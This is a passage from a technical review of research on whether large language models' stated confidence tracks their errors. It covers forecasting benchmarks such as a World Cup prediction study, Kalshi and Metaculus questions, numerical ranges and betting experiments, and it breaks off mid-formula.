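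Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, give a more favourable account. They found that models form a representation of confidence while answering, store it just after the answer and retrieve it when asked how confident they are. This representation explains variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't, and they take this as a sign that models evaluate their answers more richly. The two-stage experiments cast doubt on that interpretation, because the extra variation mostly predicted commitment. If the same is true of forecasts, a high confidence rating may mark those the model would stand by, whether or not they are accurate.

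### Asking about effort and ability

Other self-ratings may track correctness better than confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions, including confidence, the effort the task required and their ability to do it. Effort and ability usually separated successes from failures better than confidence did. On standard tasks, the AUC of the best single rating was higher than that of confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points.

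These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the comparison uses whichever rating turned out best for each model. Effort did best on tasks that needed reasoning, and ability and confidence did best on tasks that mainly needed recall, so a user would have to know which rating to trust for a new kind of question. Averaging all seven ratings gave an AUC 0.07 to 0.12 lower than confidence alone. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues fitted a statistical model to past successes and failures, the best method raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17. Much of the benefit therefore depends on having past results to learn how to weight the ratings.

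Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings across model sizes. They may still not help much in choosing between a model and a market, because an effort rating is nearly a direct report of how hard the question is, and that difficulty affects both forecasts.

### Round numbers and default levels

The models in Dai and Wang's experiments used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made little difference, as reports still clustered near the top.

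This bunching limits how finely a user can filter answers by confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values, and it reported exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. To reach 98%, a user had to go to the next available threshold and reject 39.7%. A desk that wanted to use a model only on its most reliable tenth of questions might similarly find that half of all the questions had the same top rating.

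The confidence values that models state most often also tend to be high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open reasoning models stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. The models' stated confidence was as concentrated at high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

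Some overconfidence appears to come from a default that has little to do with the question. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces a substantial share of it to a small set of internal components that are insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably. The paper suggests that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may strengthen this default, but it did not compare models before and after that training.

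Xia and colleagues examined which training texts influence a model's stated confidence. For each confidence report, they retrieved some texts that resembled the question and answer and others that resembled the request for confidence, then estimated which kind had more influence. In OLMo2-13B, the confidence texts had more influence more often, with 0.78 cases favoring the content texts for every case favoring the confidence texts. The pattern isn't universal, since the ratio was 1.42 in the smaller OLMo2-7B, and later stages of training moved it in different directions in different models. The evidence is also indirect, because the method measures similarity between training effects and does not retrain the models without the texts. The results suggest that some models learn how people express confidence without learning when it is justified.

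### Remedies without further training

Changing the scale is a simple way to make stated confidence better at discriminating between right and wrong answers. Dai and Wang found that a range of 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model they tested. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares this discrimination with how well the model performs the task itself. It rose from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick, with a smaller gain, from 0.92 to 0.95, for the stronger model, GPT-5.2.

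Merdjanovska and colleagues kept the usual scale but used the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. Their method takes the average:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit}=d).$$

If the model gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit a 100% chance of being 5, its confidence becomes 92, the weighted average of 95 and 85. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. Across the four datasets, however, discrimination improved only slightly, with AUC rising from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE was practically unchanged at 0.234. The method lets users set thresholds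 more finely, but it doesn't correct overconfidence, and it needs access to token probabilities.

Letting a model reason longer before it states its confidence can have a larger effect. Podolak and Verma gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 a set of 270 questions and controlled how much it wrote before answering. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. The two AUCs are not strictly comparable, because the model got different questions right. The comparison is cleaner on questions that required only factual recall, where 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy but raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84.

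The gain was mainly in discrimination, with average confidence falling to about 80% for wrong answers and staying near 95% for right ones. The overall average would be about 89%, but only 63% of answers were right, so the model was still far too confident. Semantic entropy from ten short samples had an AUC of 0.88 over all the questions, and stated confidence matched that only with much longer reasoning.

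A second model that read only the reasoning could predict similar confidence levels. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek had no hidden estimate of its uncertainty and had to discover it by exploring alternatives in writing. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the stored representation that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found, and the AUC of 0.66 on factual questions shows that stated confidence carried some information even without reasoning. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes similar disagreements in the wider literature about whether models can judge their own answers. It is also uncertain whether reasoning helps in practice beyond short questions, because reasoning models had no advantage in the software repairs that Barkan and colleagues studied.

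### Training models to report confidence

Further training can directly reward a model for accurate confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with supervised learning. It scores the tokens that express confidence using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best score on average when the stated probability equals the true one. The model therefore learns to choose the available confidence value closest to its chance of being correct.

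Reinforcement learning instead lets the model generate answers and strengthens the behaviour that earns a higher reward. One common reward, from a method called RLCR, is

$$R = z - (c-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence receives −0.81, and the same answer with 20% confidence receives −0.04.

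A model can learn only from the confidence values it states. Wang and colleagues prove that the update to each value is limited by how often the model already states it, so a model that almost always answers "95%" gets very little training on low values. After training Qwen3-8B with RLCR, they found that accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

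To solve this, they add a supervised stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of correct attempts and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of attempts succeed, a right answer has a target of 0.8 and a wrong one a target of 0.3. Training uses equal numbers of examples at every target value. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

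The results for Qwen3-8B separate calibration from discrimination. The training questions were all mathematical, and the general questions covered other subjects:

| Training | AUC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUC, general questions | ECE, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
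| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

In mathematics, every form of training improved both calibration and discrimination. On general questions, supervised training alone nearly halved the calibration error but made discrimination worse. Adding reinforcement learning improved both, though the final AUC of 0.713 was only 0.056 higher than the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues found the same benefit from the supervised stage with four other reinforcement-learning methods, so the result doesn't depend on the details of RLCR.

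Forecasting would be another change of subject, so a desk can't assume the gains would carry over. Also, none of these remedies was designed to show when a model beats a reference forecast, since their developers scored them only against correctness.

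## Does stated confidence track error when the model forecasts future events?

Low confidence in a forecast, unlike in a trivia answer, may reflect chance as well as ignorance. A model may find a football match hard to predict because the teams are evenly matched or because its training data included little about them. Its loss will tend to be high in both cases, so a study can find that confidence tracks error without showing whether low confidence reflects chance or ignorance.

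If the model is well calibrated, a desk can rank its forecasts by expected loss using only the distance of each event probability from 50%. Stated confidence is useful for this purpose only if it improves on that ranking.

### Seven models at the World Cup

The best evidence that confidence tracks error in forecasting comes from LLM-SoccerArena. Schröder and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 FIFA World Cup. The system stored every forecast before kickoff, so the result could not have been in any model's training data or online.

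Each model forecast each match at the start of the tournament stage, a day before kickoff and two hours before kickoff. Each time, it forecast both with and without web search, and under each condition it used two prompts, one requiring the most likely score first and the other requiring probabilities first. This produced 12 forecasts per match from each model, for a total of 1,248 per model and 8,736 overall.

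Each forecast gave probabilities for the result after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, expected goals, a likely score, a short reason and a separate confidence number. The prompt defined confidence as "the model's confidence in the overall forecast, between 0 and 1". That leaves some doubt about what the models were rating, since a forecast could have good probabilities and the wrong score.

With three outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three, so it runs from 0 to 2. If a model gives 60% to a home win, 25% to a draw and 15% to an away win, it scores 0.245 when the home team wins and 1.145 when the away team wins. Giving each outcome a one-third chance always scores 0.667.

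Schröder and colleagues ranked confidence separately for each combination of model, search condition and prompt, because 0.7 may be high for one model and low for another. They then grouped the forecasts by rank, so the top group contains each model's most confident forecasts under each search condition and prompt. Ranking within each search condition also keeps the benefit of web search out of the comparison. Search improved the mean Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512 a day before kickoff, so if models were also more confident when they could search, pooling the raw confidence numbers would have made confidence look more informative than it was.

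The mean Brier score fell from 0.620 in the lowest confidence group to 0.423 in the highest. The outcome the model rated most likely occurred in 49.8% of cases in the lowest group and 73.1% in the highest. The models' overall Brier scores differed much less, ranging from 0.506 to 0.546, so a model's confidence in a forecast was a better guide to its accuracy than which model had made it.

The 8,736 forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because the models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943 with each other. Before the tournament, every model picked Portugal to win a group that Colombia won, with and without search and under both prompts. The seven models are therefore close to one forecaster observed over 104 matches. The observed gap between the top and bottom confidence groups was 0.197. If each group held a third of the matches,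 the uncertainty in the models' overall scores would imply a margin of error of roughly 0.16 to 0.19 on that gap.

### Does confidence add anything to the probabilities?

Even if the gap is real, confidence may only be separating lopsided matches from even ones. For a calibrated forecast with three outcomes, the expected Brier score is

$$1 - (p_{\text{home}}^2 + p_{\text{draw}}^2 + p_{\text{away}}^2).$$

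If the favoured outcome has a 51% chance and the other two share the rest equally, the expected score is 0.620, the same as in the lowest confidence group. With a chance of just under 74%, the expected score is 0.423, the same as in the highest group. The favoured outcomes in those groups occurred 49.8% and 73.1% of the time, close to these two probabilities.

The results are therefore roughly what we would expect if confidence only sorted matches by the strength of the favourite. This calculation assumes calibrated probabilities, which is reasonable here because Schröder and colleagues found that the models' average probabilities broadly matched observed frequencies, with no consistent bias. For example, the average probability of a draw was 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were draws.

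Confidence could still contain further information that these averages don't reveal. A direct test would compare forecasts with the same event probabilities but different confidence. For example, if a model gives the favourite 60% in many matches, the test would check whether its forecasts with 0.8 confidence score better than those with 0.5. The benchmark's records are public, so anyone could run this test, although 104 matches would provide few close comparisons.

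A model's confidence could also have tracked its error partly because the model was more confident in group matches, where the gap between teams is often wide. The median Brier score per match rose from 0.403 in the group stage to 0.504 in the round of 16 and 0.663 in the semifinals. Schröder and colleagues warn that the late stages had few matches, so the rise may not recur in other tournaments.

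They conclude that confidence identifies easier and harder forecasts for a given model and set of conditions, but they advise managers that it "should not be interpreted as a signal whether the forecast is correct". This advice is stricter than their results require, since the favoured outcome occurred much more often in the high-confidence group. It is still sensible for anyone looking at a single match, because even in that group the favoured outcome failed to occur 27% of the time. For a desk that has bookmakers' odds, sorting matches by difficulty isn't enough, because difficulty shared by the model and the bookmakers cancels out when their forecasts are compared.

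### Calibration on Kalshi questions

KalshiBench, a benchmark by Nel, seems at first to contradict the football result. Its 300 questions come from Kalshi and cover sports, politics, entertainment and other subjects. They closed in October and November 2025, after the training cutoffs of all five models.

Nel reports an ECE of 0.120 for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.395 for the worst, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Only Opus beat a constant base-rate forecast on the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the baseline's. Opus had a skill score of 0.057, so its Brier score was about 6% lower than the baseline's. GPT-5.2 had a skill score of −0.799, so its Brier score was about 80% higher.

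But Schröder and colleagues tested ranking and Nel mainly tested calibration, so both results can hold.

Nel's calibration figures may also be partly an artefact of the prompt, which asks for confidence in "yes" whichever answer the model gives. A "no" should therefore usually come with a number below 50%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions but gave a number below 50% only once. It had probably reported its confidence in its own answer. Adding up the counts in Nel's tables shows similar mismatches for most of the other models:

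| Model | ECE | Brier skill score | Numbers below 50% | "No" answers | Error rate, all answers | Error rate above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.057 | 177 | 191 | 30.7% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | −0.407 | 42 | 204 | 35.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | −0.437 | 117 | 228 | 34.3% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | −0.446 | 70 | 211 | 32.9% | 31.1% |
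| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | −0.799 | 1 | 231 | 34.7% | 27.7% |

This mistake has a large effect on the scores. Suppose a model answers "no" with 95% confidence and the event doesn't happen. Its loss should be 0.0025, but if the number is scored as a 95% chance of "yes", the loss is 0.9025. Opus was the only model whose numbers mostly agreed with its answers, and also the only one with positive skill. Much of the difference in ECE between the models may therefore come from how they read the instruction.

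Nel also reports average confidence and error rates, which appear to avoid the problem by counting a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no". Every model was still overconfident, but by less. Opus had an average confidence of 73.8% and was right 69.3% of the time, a gap of 4.5 points. The gap was about 15 points for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen3-235B, the largest. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, it was wrong 27.7% of the time. Its confidence implied an error rate below 10%, but this is still much better than Nel's calibration table suggests, where only 33.7% of the events in its top bin happened.

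The last two columns of the table show roughly how well confidence ranks each model's forecasts. When highly confident, Opus and DeepSeek were wrong far less often than usual, GPT-5.2 was wrong somewhat less often, and Qwen and Kimi were wrong about as often. Kimi's error rate rose with its confidence, from 25.9% for answers above 70% confidence to 31.1% for those above 90%. The samples are small, with fewer than 50 answers in DeepSeek's most confident group. The results suggest that a desk should check how well confidence ranks its own model's forecasts rather than assume that the football result applies.

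The models also had little forecasting skill for their stated confidence to reflect. Their accuracy ranged from 64% to 69%, while always answering "no" would have been right about 60% of the time.

### Ranges for numerical forecasts

Confidence can also be tested with numerical forecasts, where a model can give a range that it expects to contain the true value instead of rating a forecast. A narrow range expresses high confidence, and the model can't mistakenly attach its confidence number to the wrong answer, as it can with a yes-or-no question.

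*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% prediction intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. The 1,000 questions came from news articles and covered quantities such as the 2025 shortfall in silver supply. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 news articles.

Every model's ranges were too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of true values falling inside its ranges, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

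A model could capture 90% of true values by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Qin and Andriushchenko also used a score that penalises width. For a 90% interval, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the true value, and lower is better. They calculated it on the logarithms of the values so that questions about millions don't outweigh questions about single digits. GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.4, even though its ranges contained slightly fewer true values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored poorly because its ranges were wide but contained only 68% of true values.

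In the closest parallel to the football result, Qin and Andriushchenko found that all 11 models widened their ranges when their estimates were worse, though to very different degrees. They measured the error from the midpoint of the range, then divided both the error and the width by the true value to make questions with answers of different sizes comparable.

This division may create part of the relationship by itself. Suppose a model gives a range of 80 to 120 on three questions:

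| True value | Width ÷ true value | Error ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 3 |

The model gave the same range every time, so the range carried no information about its error, but the relative width still rises with the relative error. When the model guesses too low, the relative width instead falls as the relative error rises. For example, a true value of 200 gives a relative width of 0.2 and an error of 0.5. Using the midpoint adds a second problem. If a model's central estimate is about 100 and its range is 10 to 1,000, the midpoint is 505, so a wide range can produce a large error even when the central estimate is good. The prompt also asked for a median, and measuring error from that would avoid this second problem.

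When models searched for news once, about 86% of true values fell inside their ranges, but when they searched five times, only 65% did. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models search more on harder questions. If so, the number of searches indicated difficulty that the models' ranges did not fully reflect. These figures combine all the models, so differences in how often each one searches could explain some of the drop.

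The models' ranges were also less reliable for larger quantities, although the stated confidence was always 90%. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most models' ranges contained it less than 65% of the time, and for several models the figure was below 50%. A user who knew only the rough size of the answer could therefore have predicted the ranges' reliability better than by relying on the stated confidence.

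Models responded to the confidence level in the prompt. When the prompt did not ask for 90% ranges, the share of true values inside GPT-5.4's ranges fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. Three models asked for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges widened them each time, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew as the requested level rose. A desk could correct for this by asking for a higher level than it needs, after using resolved questions to work out how much higher.

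The same experiments weaken Nel's suggestion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. Nel based this on GPT-5.2, which had the highest ECE and wrote the most, but that comparison is between different models and relies on figures that the prompt probably distorted. Qin and Andriushchenko varied the reasoning effort within the same model. Going from low to high effort helped Claude Opus 4.5, raising the share of true values inside its ranges from 65.4% to 72.6%, but made little difference to GPT-5.1, which stayed between 76% and 78% with no clear trend.

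### Scoring confidence against a crowd

A single outcome can't show whether 70% was the right probability, so some researchers compare models with a crowd of human forecasters instead. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 2,256 resolved questions from Metaculus for *Introducing FORECAST*. Most are about whether something will happen, and the rest are about when it will happen or how large a quantity will be. They tested 13 models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, all much weaker than current systems.

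For the benchmark's main results, Yuan and colleagues calculated confidence from token probabilities instead of using stated confidence, because in early trials most of these models gave too few usable numbers, or inconsistent ones, when asked how confident they were. On yes-or-no questions, more accurate models did not always have better confidence scores. GPT-2 XL was right 67% of the time and OLMo-7B-Instruct 65%, but OLMo's confidence was closer to the target, with a mean squared gap of 0.38 compared with 0.45 for GPT-2 XL.

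Performance also varied by type of question. One error measure, on which lower scores are better, compares the spread of a model's forecast with a target spread. For dates, almost every model scored between 0.96 and 1.00. The best score was 0.82, but it came from only four questions. For quantities, scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. The method of calculating confidence could also make a large difference. Two ways of combining ten outputs from Llama-7B gave accuracies of 57% and 56%, but mean squared gaps of 0.52 and 0.29.

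The target itself is questionable. For yes-or-no questions, Yuan and colleagues define it as

$$C = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln P - \ln 0.5}{\ln 2}\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the crowd gave to the outcome that occurred and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the crowd gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the target is 0.70. If the event doesn't happen, the target is 0.09, although the crowd was just as sure in both cases. The target therefore measures how well the crowd did in hindsight. It also can't exceed 0.73, so a model that is 95% confident and right counts as overconfident even if the crowd agreed with it.

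*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* uses the same formula in EvolveCast, a benchmark that tests how models react to news. The researchers matched Metaculus questions with news items to make 1,613 pairs. Six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters rated how likely each event was from 1 to 10, before and after seeing the news. The researchers then checked whether the direction of each rating's change (up, down or no change) matched that of the crowd's forecast.

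The directions matched in only 22% to 35% of cases, and in 21% to 34% with token probabilities. Every model was also further from the crowd after it was given the news than before, with the average squared gap growing by 0.021 to 0.024 for the ratings. Models trained to reason did better than their ordinary counterparts, particularly at the larger sizes.

The test was probably too harsh on the models, though. The researchers counted even one-point movements in the crowd's forecast, but a rating from 1 to 10 can move only in large steps. A model might treat the news as slightly favourable but leave its rating at 6, and so fail to match a crowd that had moved from 60% to 61%. On questions that resolved "no", the formula may also make a model that correctly lowered its rating appear to disagree with the crowd. If the researchers applied the formula as written, the crowd's target on those questions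 rises as the event becomes less likely.

The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The best one matched the crowd 49% of the time, compared with 34% when it gave ratings. The larger models often answered "not at all", so some of this improvement may come from cases where the crowd's forecast did not move. The two larger reasoning models did worse when given the full history of news instead of the latest item.

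Another version of the prompt included the crowd's forecast, but this brought no measurable improvement. That is discouraging for a desk that hopes to improve a model's judgements by showing it the reference forecast, though larger models may use the forecast better than these did.

### Evidence on newer models

The newest model in the main analyses of these five benchmarks is Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. Schröder and colleagues also requested forecasts from Claude Fable 5, but more than half of the requests failed, and they left it out of their main results. The improvement between generations on numerical ranges suggests that the calibration errors reported for older models may overstate those of current ones, but it is weaker evidence about ranking.

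For recent models, stated confidence is probably a fair guide to which football matches they will forecast well. On mixed Kalshi questions, it was informative for some models and almost useless for others. When models gave ranges for quantities, they were all overconfident, though the width of a range may still give some indication of the size of the error. The evidence is weakest on whether confidence reflects a model's ignorance as well as the question's difficulty, because none of these benchmarks compared forecasts with the same event probability but different stated confidence.

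## Does stated confidence pick out the questions on which the model beats the reference?

Only one published study appears to have tested directly whether stated confidence shows when a model beats a reference forecast. In an appendix, Tiwari and colleagues found that four language models were no more likely to beat the reference on questions where they stated higher confidence. The AUCs for wins ran from 0.463 to 0.501, so even the best of the four was at chance. However, the models were weak, and the test counted wins without measuring their size.

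### The questions and the models

Tiwari and colleagues collected 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions, each with a reference forecast based only on information available on the forecast date. The reference forecasts came from two markets, Polymarket and the play-money site Manifold, for 2,941 questions and from crowds of human forecasters for 1,513. For the other 520, which concerned quantities such as economic indicators, stock prices and counts of conflict events, they came from statistical models.

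The four language models were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta. The number before the "b" in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. Each model received the question, the resolution rules and the forecast date, but not the reference forecast, and it had no web search. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, compared with 0.0757 for the reference forecasts after calibration.

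For the confidence test, a model won a question if its squared error was strictly lower than that of the reference forecast before calibration. Tiwari and colleagues then calculated how well each of several signals ranked wins above losses:

| Signal | Raw AUC | Raw AUC, reversed if below 0.5 | AUC after fitting to past questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, gpt-oss-20b | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.548 |
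| Stated confidence, gpt-oss-120b | 0.463 | 0.537 | 0.572 |
| Stated confidence, Llama 8b | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| Stated confidence, Llama 70b | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.560 |
| Entropy or sharpness | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.562 |
| Disagreement | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.608 |
| Model's estimate of its chance of winning | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.611 |
| Fitted competence score | – | – | 0.681 |

The third column is calculated from the second by arithmetic. Entropy and sharpness both measure how far a model's event probability is from 50%. Disagreement is the gap between the model's forecast and the reference. The competence score, fitted on earlier resolved questions, estimates how likely each model is to win.

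The AUC of 0.463 means that gpt-oss-120b tended to be slightly more confident on questions it lost. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with nearly 5,000 questions per model, the AUC of an uninformative signal would have a standard error of about 0.01, provided the model won at least a fifth of them. The AUC for gpt-oss-120b is therefore probably below chance, while Llama 8b's is indistinguishable from chance.

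The result may be below chance partly because the models were more confident on lopsided questions. Suppose a market gives an event a 2% chance and a model gives it 5%. The model will lose to the market whenever the event doesn't happen, which is nearly always, but only by 0.0021. On a question where the market says 45%, the model has a much better chance of winning, whether it forecasts above or below that. A model that is more confident on the first kind of question will therefore win less often when it is confident, even though its forecasts there are good. Tiwari and colleagues did not test this explanation.

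### Learning which way to read a signal

If high confidence goes with fewer wins, a desk could treat low confidence as a sign that the model will win. The last column of the table allows for this. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a signal into a probability of winning, using only questions that had already resolved. The fit determined whether a high signal predicted a win or a loss. The regression also included a separate adjustment for each of the nine sources of reference forecasts.

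With this help, stated confidence reached AUCs of 0.533 to 0.572, but much of the improvement probably came from the source adjustments. Reversing the scale alone, where necessary, would have given AUCs of 0.501 to 0.537. The fitted AUCs are 0.032 to 0.036 higher for all four models, and such a similar increase suggests that the regression added the same information each time. This is clearest for Llama 8b, whose confidence was at chance in either direction but whose fitted AUC was 0.533.

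The source of a question can help predict wins because some references are much weaker than others. The calibrated reference had a Brier score of 0.060 on Polymarket questions but 0.242 on questions about stock prices from Yahoo Finance, where it was hardly better than always forecasting 50%. To find out what confidence contributed, we would need the AUC of a regression that used only the source, which the paper doesn't report.

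### Asking the model whether it will win

Tiwari and colleagues gave each model its own forecast and the reference forecast, and asked for the probability that its own would have the lower squared error. Unlike "how confident are you?", this question is about relative error, and the model can see the forecast it has to beat. It is also the question the desk most wanted answered in the rate-cut case.

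The answers had a raw AUC of 0.594, well above that of stated confidence. But the disagreement between the two forecasts, which the desk can calculate without asking the model another question, had an AUC of 0.589. The paper doesn't test whether the models' answers add any information beyond the disagreement, so most of the improvement may come from having both forecasts rather than from the models' knowledge of their own strengths.

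If a model is consistent, its stated confidence adds little to its forecast. In the rate-cut case, the model's forecast already implies a 45% chance of beating the reference. If the model gives a very different chance after seeing the market price, it has in effect changed its forecast, and the desk could just ask for a new forecast instead.

When Tiwari and colleagues showed models the reference before they forecast, the models became slightly more accurate but less useful as a second opinion. Their Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the combination value of their forecasts fell from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The average gap between the models' forecasts and the reference fell from 12.6 percentage points to 7.2, and the correlation between the two rose from 0.60 to 0.84. A desk that wants to ask the comparative question should therefore collect the model's forecast before revealing the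 reference.

### How much does an AUC of 0.681 mean?

The competence score did best, at 0.681 against about 0.5 for raw stated confidence, but that gap doesn't cleanly measure how much more useful a model's history is than its stated confidence. The competence score combines several comparative signals with the source of the question, whereas raw stated confidence is a single unadjusted number. Comparing 0.681 with the fitted figures for stated confidence is fairer and gives a gap of 0.109 to 0.148. Even then, each row for stated confidence covers one model, while the competence score covers all four, so the score may also benefit from differences in how often the models win.

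A deeper problem with the target is that, if the reference is well calibrated, the desk can work out the model's chance of winning without knowing anything about the model's ability. The model wins whenever the outcome falls on its side of the reference, so its chance of winning is the probability the reference gives to an outcome on that side.

Suppose a well-calibrated market gives 10% on every question in a set, while a model forecasts 5% on half of them and 20% on the other half. The model beats the market on 90% of questions in the first half and 10% in the second. A rule that predicts a win whenever the model's forecast is below the market's has an AUC of 0.90 for wins, far above anything in the table. But the model is worse than the market in both halves, with expected advantages of −0.0025 and −0.01, so the desk should never use its forecast in place of the market's.

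The paper doesn't compare its signals with this rule. Part of the 0.681 may reflect the same simple relationship between the two forecasts. Part of the 0.552 for sharpness may too, because a forecast near 0% or 100% is more likely to be more extreme than the reference. Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether these signals rank actual reductions in loss, and the competence score again did better than stated confidence. This test is better evidence for the score than its AUC, though it measures improvement in a combined forecast, not in the model's forecast alone.

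The low AUCs for stated confidence show that confidence did not pick out the questions on which the model won. Confidence may still have been higher on questions where the model won by more or lost by less.

### Did confidence track error in the same models?

We also don't know whether stated confidence tracked the models' own error on these questions, because Tiwari and colleagues don't report it. If it did, the result would clearly show that confidence can track a model's error without showing where the model beats the reference. Otherwise, the result might only show that four small or ageing models give poor confidence ratings. Both are plausible, since on the Kalshi questions that Nel studied, confidence was informative about error for some models and almost useless for others.

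The paper doesn't give the prompt used to ask for confidence either. A model might have rated its confidence that the event would happen, in its yes-or-no answer, or in its probability estimate, and Nel's results show that models easily confuse these.

The models couldn't search for news. A market price can move within minutes when news breaks, but a model without search can't know that anything has happened, so its confidence can't reflect one of the main reasons the market might be ahead. Nobody seems to have published the same test with models that can search.

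All the forecasts were retrospective, so some information about outcomes could have reached the training data, even though every question was dated at least 31 days after the model's assumed knowledge cutoff. Such leakage is unlikely to explain the low AUCs, because it would probably make the affected forecasts both confident and correct, which would make confidence look more useful than it is.

### Bets as a measure of confidence

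Instead of asking for a rating, researchers can have a model stake money on its judgement. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tried this with three models, which predicted whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. Each predictor started with 1,000,000 fictional coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction, at even odds. It learned the results after each of four rounds of 25 questions. Across nine runs, larger stakes went with more accurate predictions:

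| Stake, in coins | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two bets lost in the last row, which Todasco emphasises, but that row covers just 3% of the predictions. The AUC for correctness, calculated from these four bands, is about 0.62, which is useful but no higher than for many stated confidence ratings.

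The design probably accounts for part of the pattern. Stakes in a round could not total more than the predictor's bankroll, so the average stake in the first round could be at most 6,667 coins. By the final round, the typical bankroll had grown enough to allow an average stake of about 28,700 coins. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.2% over the same period, so large stakes were probably concentrated in rounds where the predictors were more accurate anyway.

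The six answering models also differed widely in accuracy. Four got 90% to 97% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Someone who always bet on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the predictors. A large stake may often have meant only that the predictor had recognised a strong model from its description.

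The even odds also limit what a forecasting desk can learn from the experiment. They amount to a reference forecast of 50% on every question. Against that constant forecast, a signal that tracks the model's error necessarily tracks its advantage over the reference too. So even a perfect relationship between stakes and accuracy would not show that a model stakes more on questions where it could beat a real market.

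Bets at market odds come closer, because a sensible stake depends on the price as well as on the model's forecast. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising the long-run growth of a bankroll, the share to stake is

$$\frac{rp - (1-p)}{r},$$

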